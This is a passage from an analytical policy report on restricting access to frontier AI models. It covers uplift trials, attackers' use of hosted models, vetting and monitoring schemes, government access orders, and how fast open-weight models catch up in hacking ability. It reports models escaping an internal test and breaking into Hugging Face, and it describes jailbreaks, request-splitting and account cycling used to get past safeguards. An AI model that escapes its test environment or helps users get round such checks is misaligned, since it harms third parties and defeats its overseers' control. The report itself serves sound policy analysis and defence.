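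In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. It reported that graders thought people would need 15 working days to reproduce the test teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5 (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). No team's plan had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews most major releases, agreed with the decision but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. He also wanted Anthropic to specify what result would have crossed the threshold. In *Review of the CB risk determination*, outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision noted that the decision depended heavily on tests with human participants. The newest automated test for CB-2 that they knew of dated from May.

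### What attackers have used models for

For fraud and hacking, there is evidence from real attacks. Bengio and colleagues say the use of AI in scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but they found little systematic data on how common or damaging it is. Most of what we know comes from threat-intelligence reports, in which companies and security agencies describe the attackers they have observed.

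Reports from early 2025 describe AI models giving attackers modest help. Google's threat-intelligence team reported that January that state-backed hackers were using its Gemini models for research, translation and fixing code, which made them more productive but gave them no new abilities. In October, OpenAI similarly reported that attackers were adding AI to "old playbooks" to work faster. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT up to three times as often to identify scams as to carry them out.

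Anthropic's report of August 2025 contained more worrying cases. One criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and then demanded money not to publish it. Another sold ransomware, which locks a victim's files, for $400 to $1,200 a copy, and seemed unable to build its essential parts without Claude. North Korean workers with little programming skill used Claude to get and keep jobs at foreign technology companies, earning money for their government.

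In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign, discovered in mid-September, in which a model did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Human operators stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. They also had to check Claude's work, because it sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery. The group relied mainly on widely available hacking tools rather than building new ones.

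Claude mostly saved this group labour. A state-sponsored team presumably already knew how to break into a company, and Claude let a few people attack many targets at once. We cannot tell from Anthropic's account how many of the successful intrusions would have happened without Claude. The account also describes models from 2025. In May of that year, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that advanced attacks would still need skilled people until 2027, but models' hacking ability rose sharply in 2026, as tests of Mythos Preview showed.

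AI companies mainly see what happens on their own services. In November 2025 Google described malware that a Russian military intelligence group had used against Ukraine. While running, the malware queried one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, which no American company could have withheld. Threat reports from the makers of hosted models will tend to miss such cases, so they may overstate how important hosted models are to attackers.

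There is much less evidence of this kind for terrorism. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, was still a prediction of how the first such attack might happen. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* describes many of the feared uses as hypothetical, since terrorists have usually preferred cheap and reliable tools to sophisticated ones. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts a cumulative effect, with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses. Restricting a model's knowledge of biology would not prevent either of these uses.

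### Novices, skilled criminals and states

Developers rarely specify in enough detail which attacker they have in mind. James Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes before testing a model: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This detail matters because, as the results above show, the same model can be nearly useless to one person and very useful to another.

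Novices have the most to learn, but they also find it hardest to use what a model tells them. Red-teamers working with Mythos 5.1 found that people who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. In biology, people with some training may therefore gain the most. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a commentary on the laboratory trial, argues that help to experts matters more than help to novices and will come first. This is plausible, but no trial as thorough as the one with 153 novices has tested it. METR warns that trials with teams of experts will be harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

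A large relative gain can be a small absolute one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises a novice's chance of completing an attack from 0.1% to 1%, and a trained person's from 10% to 30%. The novice's chance grows tenfold and the trained person's threefold, but if 100 novices and 20 trained people try, the model adds about one success among the novices and four among the trained people. With 1,000 novices, it would add nine among them. Which group a restriction should target depends on how many people in each would try, and nobody knows those numbers for biological weapons.

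Hacking is different because the model can do the work as well as explain it. The ransomware seller could get a working program without becoming a good programmer. Novices may therefore gain more from models in hacking than in biology. Skilled criminals gain mostly in scale, as the theft from 17 organisations suggests. They are also more likely to have other options, such as buying tools or hiring help, so they would lose less if a provider cut off their access.

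States need a restricted model least, because they can employ specialists, and some can train their own models or try to steal the weights. But a model can still help them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain chemical or biological weapons programmes, and the company thinks frontier models could accelerate these programmes. The Chinese group caught in 2025 evidently found a hosted American model worth using. Denying a state such a model may slow its attack and make it more expensive, but is less likely to determine whether the attack succeeds. A restriction matters more to a novice who would fail without the model, provided that the model would have enabled them to succeed.

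### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

An uplift trial usually compares people using a model with people using only the internet. But by 2026, an attacker without access to the newest hosted model could use an older one or download an open-weight model, so the marginal risk from any one model may be small.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a framework for assessing marginal risk. It was written about open-weight models but is useful for others. An analyst should first specify the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have, and then establish how much of the harm already happens without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst can then look for evidence of what the models add. The framework also requires the analyst to consider how easily society could defend against the added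 risk, and to state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some. A study might show that a model could explain something dangerous without checking whether a search engine could do the same. In their own analysis, they judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images made of real people without their consent, but low for automated discovery of software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools. The judgement about software flaws soon became outdated, as such findings can.

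The framework makes it harder to justify a restriction with an alarming demonstration alone, but it can also support releasing a model. James Zhang recounts that when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical biology questions. But open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b. By that test, releasing gpt-oss-120b added little to what anyone could already download.

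Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the previous model, each developer can truthfully call its own addition small, but after ten releases the chance is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. Two rival companies could produce this result by taking turns releasing models, each citing the other's last model as the baseline. The weakest policy in the industry could also set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risk had changed and publicly acknowledging the decision.

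One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. Anthropic's scale for expert ratings sets zero at the help a person gets from textbooks and a simple web search, however good rival models have become. A fixed baseline shows how much danger has built up over the years, which a government needs to know when deciding whether to regulate the whole industry.

Defenders of judging a model by the risk it adds can answer that a company controls only its own model. If an equally capable one is free to download, withholding another will inconvenience honest users and stop very few attackers, no matter how much risk has risen since 2022. They can also argue that total risk need not keep growing, because defences improve too, as when a company repairs the flaws that last year's models could find. Both points are sound, but the first assumes that the rival would have released its model anyway. A developer whose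 release prompts others to follow, or gives them a model to build on, is responsible for more than the small added risk it measured at the time.

A developer deciding on a release should use both baselines because they measure different things. Marginal risk shows what restricting one model would achieve while the alternatives stay available. If the marginal risk is small but the total increase in risk since the first models is large, the developers or governments involved would have to act together or strengthen defences at other steps of the attack.

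## Whether a provider can keep the wrong users out

Restricting access to a model prevents harm only if the provider can recognise attackers or refuse their requests. In the formula used earlier, d is the share of attackers who lose access. Nobody has a reliable figure for d, because providers can count the accounts they have closed but not the attackers they never noticed. We have to judge it from how the controls work and how they have failed.

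### What a provider can see and do

A company that hosts a model can monitor its use and withdraw access. To apply these controls to the right people, the company must rely on what customers tell it or what they ask the model to do.

A provider can ask an individual to prove their identity, and a company to explain what it does and who will use the model. These checks make a banned customer easier to recognise, but they reveal little about anyone's intentions. Providers can also restrict what a model is used for. OpenAI, for example, allows its vetted security customers to test only systems that they own or have permission to test. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber, its newest hacking model, to stay within the limits a user sets. That should keep the model off other people's networks,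 unless the user lies about who owns them.

Providers learn more from the requests themselves. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company uses AI systems called classifiers to screen requests to the model as they arrive, and reviews past use for patterns of misuse.

A provider can restrict a user it suspects of misuse without closing the account. Requests blocked on Fable 5 go to an older model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

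Providers also ban users. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including scammers, hackers and authoritarian governments. We can't tell from this figure what share of abusive users OpenAI found, or how many came back under other names.

A banned user can also go to a rival company, which is one reason for companies to share warnings. OpenAI has said that any leading model could be misused for hacking, and TechRadar's *OpenAI admits new models likely to pose 'high' cybersecurity risk* reports that the company belongs to a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, for this reason. In June 2026 Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The draft has four criteria: how far a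 jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily someone could find it. The first roughly measures marginal risk. A shared scale would help companies and governments agree on which jailbreaks are urgent, but it would not stop someone banned by one company from signing up with another, because it rates techniques rather than customers.

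### Looking for 100 people among a million

Suppose a hosted model has a million users, 100 of them malicious, and a check catches 95% of the malicious users but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. (These numbers are invented.) The check flags 95 malicious users and 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of the people it flags are malicious. This happens even though the check is quite accurate, because honest users outnumber malicious ones by about 10,000 to one.

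If the provider closed every flagged account, it would shut out about 105 honest customers for each attacker. A stricter check could easily make this ratio worse. If catching 99 attackers instead of 95 doubled the false alarm rate, the provider would flag another 9,999 honest customers to stop four more attackers. Anthropic accepted this kind of trade-off in June with an improved classifier that blocked a newly reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless programming work.

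The provider can do better by checking flagged users a second time. A second check that was just as accurate, and made its mistakes independently of the first, would leave about 90 attackers and 100 honest users, so nearly half the remaining suspects would be malicious. But a human reviewer who spent half an hour on each case would need about 5,000 hours, and could read only the conversations that the company has kept. A milder response also makes false alarms more tolerable, because an honest user who gets an answer from an older model loses much less than one who loses the account.

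Under a trusted-access programme, the provider offers an ability only to people who pass its vetting. Suppose 20,000 of the million users apply, including all 100 attackers, and the provider uses the same check as before.

| | Admit everyone, then screen | Deny everyone, then vet applicants |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Attackers stopped | 95 | 95 |
| Attackers who get the ability | 5 | 5 |
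| Honest people wrongly flagged | 9,999 | 199 |
| Malicious share of those flagged | 0.9% | 32% |
| Honest people without the ability | 9,999 | 980,199 |

Vetting produces only 294 flags, few enough for a small team to investigate properly. The provider could check 20,000 applicants much more thoroughly than a million users, and might then admit fewer than five attackers. But the 980,000 people who never applied go without the ability. Many of them have no use for it, but some do, and a count of false alarms would not include them.

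Screening an open service mostly errs by accusing honest people of misuse, while vetting mostly errs by excluding them. However, an attacker who passes vetting may do more damage than one on an open service, because providers tend to reserve their most permissive models for vetted users.

### What vetted users get

OpenAI's trusted-access programme for security work has grown since spring 2026 and is now called Daybreak. It has two main tiers, Blue and Red, and GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. The table follows OpenAI's published rules for applicants.

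| Access | Who qualifies | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | General models with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on several general models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with rare exceptions for individuals | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber |
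| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval | OpenAI's most advanced hacking model |

The Blue and Red tiers differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests for advanced hacking work, such as combining several software flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% for Red users. Blue is meant for more routine defensive work, such as reviewing code and responding to break-ins. An attacker would therefore have gained nearly all of the help this test measured by getting into Red, but very little of it by getting into Blue.

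OpenAI also requires the stricter check for its newer general models. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but only Red users get fewer from GPT-6.2 Astra. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) similarly propose that the whole industry narrow access as a model's capability and potential for harm increase. They would have independent bodies set the tiers, whereas OpenAI writes its own rules and decides who meets them.

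An individual who applies for Blue must be an adult with a paid account, verify their identity, and protect the account with a physical security key. OpenAI can withdraw approval if the user removes the key. Organisations describe their security work and how they intend to use the models, and their administrators then choose which employees get access. Paying for a large contract does not guarantee approval. The extra permissions are off by default, even for approved users. Customers sign legal statements about how they will use the models, and may not resell access or build it into products for others.

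OpenAI continues to monitor users after vetting them. Daybreak approval does not exempt a customer from OpenAI's normal data retention, and OpenAI says it controls access partly through monitoring. With GPT-6 Cyber, it added more frequent checks when a user asks for something high-risk. At the end of October, OpenAI told Blue users with personal accounts that it would use data from their sessions to improve its models and safeguards, even if they had chosen not to share it. Some users feared that OpenAI would train competing products on their work. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that users could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. The dispute is hard to avoid because a provider most needs to watch the users with the most dangerous permissions, and their work is often confidential.

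Vetting can also fail because of technical faults. OpenAI found one in its verification process, removed the affected individuals from Blue, apologised and told them to apply again. This suggests some people got in without a proper check, although OpenAI did not say how many or report any misuse by them.

Anthropic's planned programme for biologists raises different vetting problems. A security firm can produce a contract in which a client authorises a test, and when a hosted model carries out a hacking task, the provider can watch at least part of the work. A biologist can name an employer, a laboratory and a research project, but the provider cannot see what happens in the laboratory afterwards.

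### How the wrong people get in

Someone who cannot pass vetting may use the account of someone who has. Physical security keys protect against stolen passwords, but they do less to stop an approved user from sharing or selling access. Approved organisations can use GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses they have registered, which makes casual sharing harder. On ordinary accounts, a banned user can open a new account and try again. If a check catches 95% of malicious accounts, and each new account is an independent test, a person who opens 14 accounts has about an even chance of getting at least one past the check. Identity checks help mainly by making each new account more expensive.

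Harmful work can also look ordinary when it is split into separate requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes a series of requests that each resemble normal research but together may reveal a cyberattack. To detect such an attack, a provider has to connect requests made at different times, and perhaps from different accounts. It will still miss an attacker who divides the work among several companies, unless the companies share information.

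Connecting requests conflicts with the "zero data retention" that many business customers want, which means that a provider does not keep prompts or answers after processing them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic initially required business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days' retention. Anthropic argued that it needed the records to study jailbreaks and stop attacks, but admitted that the policy damaged goodwill with customers. It later planned to let eligible companies store the data themselves.

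In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposed a way to detect misuse without letting OpenAI's staff read customers' conversations. Automated systems would look for patterns across a customer's requests, which would stay on the customer's own servers or in storage that only the customer could unlock. OpenAI's staff would learn the type and severity of a problem, and the customer would receive the full alert and could investigate. This is sensible if one employee is abusing a company's account. But if the company itself is the attacker, OpenAI would have to decide whether to cut it off without seeing its requests.

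Insiders can get round vetting because they already have access or can give it to others. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports that OpenAI lists programmes against insider risk among its defences. The best-documented case of unauthorised access to a restricted model began in April 2026, when Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online chat group reached the model on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They still had access about two weeks later, when Bloomberg broke the story. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and Anthropic said it was investigating.

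The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, so the case is evidence of weak access controls rather than of harm. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. A rough calculation supports him. If 3,000 people have access, and each has a one in a thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is 95%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have obtained the model. That is speculation, but if an informal chat group could get in unnoticed, a skilled intelligence service might too.

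Anthropic could in principle shut the group out, because the model was still running on computers under its control. It could do nothing of the kind if someone stole the weights. OpenAI now encrypts the saved copies of GPT-6 Astra and similar models, and has isolated its internal systems more strictly. (A rival can also reproduce some of a model's abilities by training on its answers, without stealing anything.)

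### When the government decides who gets access

In June 2026 the American government twice overrode companies' own decisions about who could use their models. On 12 June an export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led the company to withdraw both models from everyone three days after releasing them. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

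Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic says that less capable models found the same flaws, and that all eight of the other models it tested could produce the same demonstration. These included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which the order did not cover. If Anthropic is right, this jailbreak added almost no risk, and attackers could still get the same help elsewhere after Fable 5 was withdrawn. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. It also says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

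Nationality is also a poor guide to who will misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to follow the order exactly, it would have blocked all foreign users, however honest, while American criminals kept their access. The order's actual effects were also uneven. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos kept their access to the earlier Mythos Preview while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. Such controls might make a future order less disruptive, but they would not make it better at excluding the people likely to misuse a model.

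Acting quickly has some merit, because a government that hears of a new jailbreak may not know at first how serious it is, and a provider can restore a hosted model once the danger proves small. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a better classifier. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the order arbitrary and suggests that its real cause was the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, though that motive is unproven.

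The order showed that a government can make a hosted model unavailable to the public within hours. It is not evidence that anyone had been misusing Fable 5, or that misuse fell while the model was unavailable. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result. With no comparison for the nineteen days without the model, and no public count of attacks before and after, we cannot tell how many attacks the order prevented.

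The government intervened before the public release of GPT-5.6. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed a limited release on 26 June. This was easier to carry out than the order against Anthropic, because OpenAI could start with a short list of approved customers instead of sorting through millions of existing ones. Again, nobody has shown how the restriction affected misuse.

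The limited release also did not address accidents. Over the summer, OpenAI's 5.6 models took part in a series of unauthorised hacks that were accidents rather than misuse by a customer. In one, models escaped from an internal test and broke into part of Hugging Face, a website that distributes AI models. Vetting customers could not have prevented that attack because it began inside OpenAI.

The voluntary framework for government testing before release is meant to be more orderly. Just Security points out that the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new law from Congress to create a compulsory licensing scheme lawfully. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues, in effect, that the legal form matters little. It treats what happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirming its author's earlier prediction that the voluntary scheme would work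 as compulsory approval. Companies may well agree to a voluntary request just after seeing a competitor lose its newest product overnight.

The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. Without published criteria or test results, outsiders cannot check which models the process has delayed, why, or whether the customers it approves are less likely to misuse a model than those it turns away.

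## How a restricted capability reaches everyone else

Even if a provider kept every attacker away from its best model, the restriction would stop working once those attackers could get equally good help elsewhere. The share of excluded attackers who find such a substitute, s in the earlier formula, tends to rise over time because training a model of a given ability gets cheaper, other developers catch up, and some of them publish their weights.

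### Falling costs

Chip makers sell more computing power per dollar each year, and researchers keep finding ways to train models with less of it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) collects estimates of both trends. Computing power per dollar doubled about every two years for the chips used in machine learning. The computation needed to train an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into categories) to a fixed accuracy halved every nine months. Together, these rates would cut the cost of training about 3.6-fold a year. Actual prices have fallen at a similar rate. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard set of pictures cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

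If the cost fell by two-thirds every year, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $37 million after three years and $4 million after five. Only governments and very large companies can spend $1 billion on a model, but a start-up might raise $37 million, and a successful ransomware gang might have $4 million.

Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, meaning that more people can afford a given level of performance over time. The same improvements also have a performance effect, meaning that a fixed budget buys better models over time. A company that spends $1 billion on a model three years from now would get one that would cost $27 billion today. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and can stay ahead while their older capabilities spread.

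A lead in AI capability protects other people only if someone uses it for defence. A gang with a three-year-old model can still break into a hospital's computers if that model can exploit the hospital's software, even when much better models exist. The hospital is safer if its suppliers have already used a newer model to find and fix the flaws. In some fields, a better model may not help the defender enough. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that cannot easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

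Their account simplifies by assuming that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that people use only the models they train themselves. The first two assumptions probably make diffusion look faster than it is, because the leading companies have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret. Published research makes the second assumption more realistic, since a method that one company describes can save all its rivals money. Even a description of the result can help, as when students reproduced GPT-2 before OpenAI had released the full model. The third assumption makes diffusion look much slower than it is, because many people use models that somebody else trained.

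Lower costs also make a capability worth acquiring for more actors. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, models each actor as comparing the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, the number of actors a government will tolerate having the capability may stay the same. The government then has to keep out more of them, so its controls can become less effective even if the policy doesn't change.

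Suppose, as an invented example, that three organisations would pay $1 billion for a capability, 30 in total would pay at least $37 million, and 300 in total would pay at least $4 million. The government wants only the first three to have it. If the capability costs $1 billion at first and the cost falls to a third of its previous level each year, the government has nobody to keep out at the start, 27 organisations to keep out after three years, and 297 after five. If each one costs the same to watch, enforcement costs eleven times as much after five years as after three.

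Export controls and rules for cloud computing companies make a capability more expensive to acquire, which mainly affects actors for whom it was barely worth the price. With costs falling threefold a year, a measure that doubles the price delays those actors by about seven and a half months, and one that raises it tenfold delays them by about two years. Sytsma concludes that such controls work for a limited time. A government can extend the delay by using enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises.

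### Rivals, published weights and distillation

In 2026, attackers did not have to wait until they could afford to train a model with advanced hacking abilities, because a large developer had trained one and released its weights. About five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that models with similar abilities had arrived. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at the company pointed to an open-weight model from Z.ai. Falling training costs cannot explain how quickly these abilities spread. Even if costs fell threefold each year, a model that cost $1 billion to train would still cost about $630 million five months later.

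How quickly a restricted capability spreads therefore depends heavily on what a few well-funded developers decide. If a rival catches up but keeps its model's weights private, it can restrict access too, although attackers can then try to get past either company's checks. If it publishes the weights, anyone who can run the model has the capability.

Running an open-weight model can be cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares the cost of long simulated attacks on a computer network. At the developers' advertised prices, one run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, though V4-Pro did not get as far in the attack.

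Those prices are for models running in data centres. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Even at one byte per parameter, it would need 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Someone who wants to run it privately must own or rent powerful servers, and a company that rents them out might notice abuse. But this obstacle probably won't last long for any given capability. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the best models within a year.

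A developer can also learn from a rival's hosted model without obtaining its weights, by sending it many questions and training a model of its own to reproduce the answers. This method, called distillation, can be much cheaper than working out how to produce good answers from scratch. A filter on the rival's model therefore limits misuse of that model and also keeps the answers it blocks out of the developer's training data.

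The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that this might explain why Kimi K3 was close to the leading American models on standard tests but far behind them on hacking. If Moonshot had trained it on answers from Claude, those answers would have included little advanced hacking. The explanation is plausible but unproven, and the gap soon narrowed. Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, and that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 81% about three months later. Moonshot said it gave the new model much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for successes. If practice produced most of the improvement in hacking, blocking a rival's access to answers will only delay that improvement.

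### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking a new open-weight model, finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as well, and counting the time between the two releases. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) applied this method to a general index of ability in June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and the method cannot show how long an open-weight model will take to reach that score.

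AISI measured the lag in hacking ability with two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks that required skills such as finding software flaws or breaking codes. The 18 easiest were suitable for a technically trained person who knows little about security, while the eight hardest usually need at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

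AISI also built simulated computer networks in which a model must plan and carry out an entire attack after getting initial access. One, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had only a few networks. A model may also stop because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the technical skill for the next step. The networks have no active defenders, so success in them does not mean a model could break into a well-defended company.

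From these results, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking. Its internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The American government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got similar results that month. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines many tests using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. Researchers can then compare models that were not all given the same tests. GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

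A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. ExploitBench tests how far models can exploit 41 recent flaws in part of the Chrome browser. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on it, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot published its weights and found that it scored 32% on ExploitBench. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and a 10% success rate may be enough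 for an attacker who can try repeatedly without getting caught.

Epoch AI has found that open-weight models lag the best closed models by less in general ability than in hacking. It estimated that the average lag in general ability was three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and it likens the later gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For hacking, its *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general estimate, from 3 December. It put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, 177 days behind.

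| Measured by | Date | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking, combined tests | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Average since January | 4 months |
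| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the variation comes from what the tests measure. AISI found that open-weight models can be close behind on short tasks and further behind on long ones. They may also do better on public tests than on private ones, because developers can prepare for a public test, or its answers may end up in the training data. On a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% in CAISI's evaluation, against 89.6% for Mythos Preview. On a private programming test that CAISI wrote, the scores were 41.7% and 80.1%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

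The measured lag also depends on which release date researchers use. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Those 12 days are a noticeable part of a three-month lag. The later date is usually better for assessing misuse, because Moonshot can't monitor users or withdraw the model once the weights are public. Researchers also have to decide whether to compare open-weight models with every closed model or only with those the public can use. Including a model such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, can make the lag longer.

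Finally, the scores are uncertain. CAISI reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench in one assessment and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. When the best closed models improve slowly, a difference of a few points can change which closed model an open-weight model matches most closely, and so shift the estimated lag by a month or more. We can therefore infer little from a difference of a month or two between two published lags.

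### Why the next lag may be different

Even an accurate measurement of past lag may not predict how long open-weight models will take to match the newest closed model. Suppose the best closed models score 40 in January, 42 in February, 44 in March and 70 in April, and an open-weight model scores 44 in June. Its lag is three months, but we can't tell from that whether developers will need five months or two years to produce an open-weight model that scores 70. This limit matters because governments and companies are most likely to restrict a model just after a large jump in ability.

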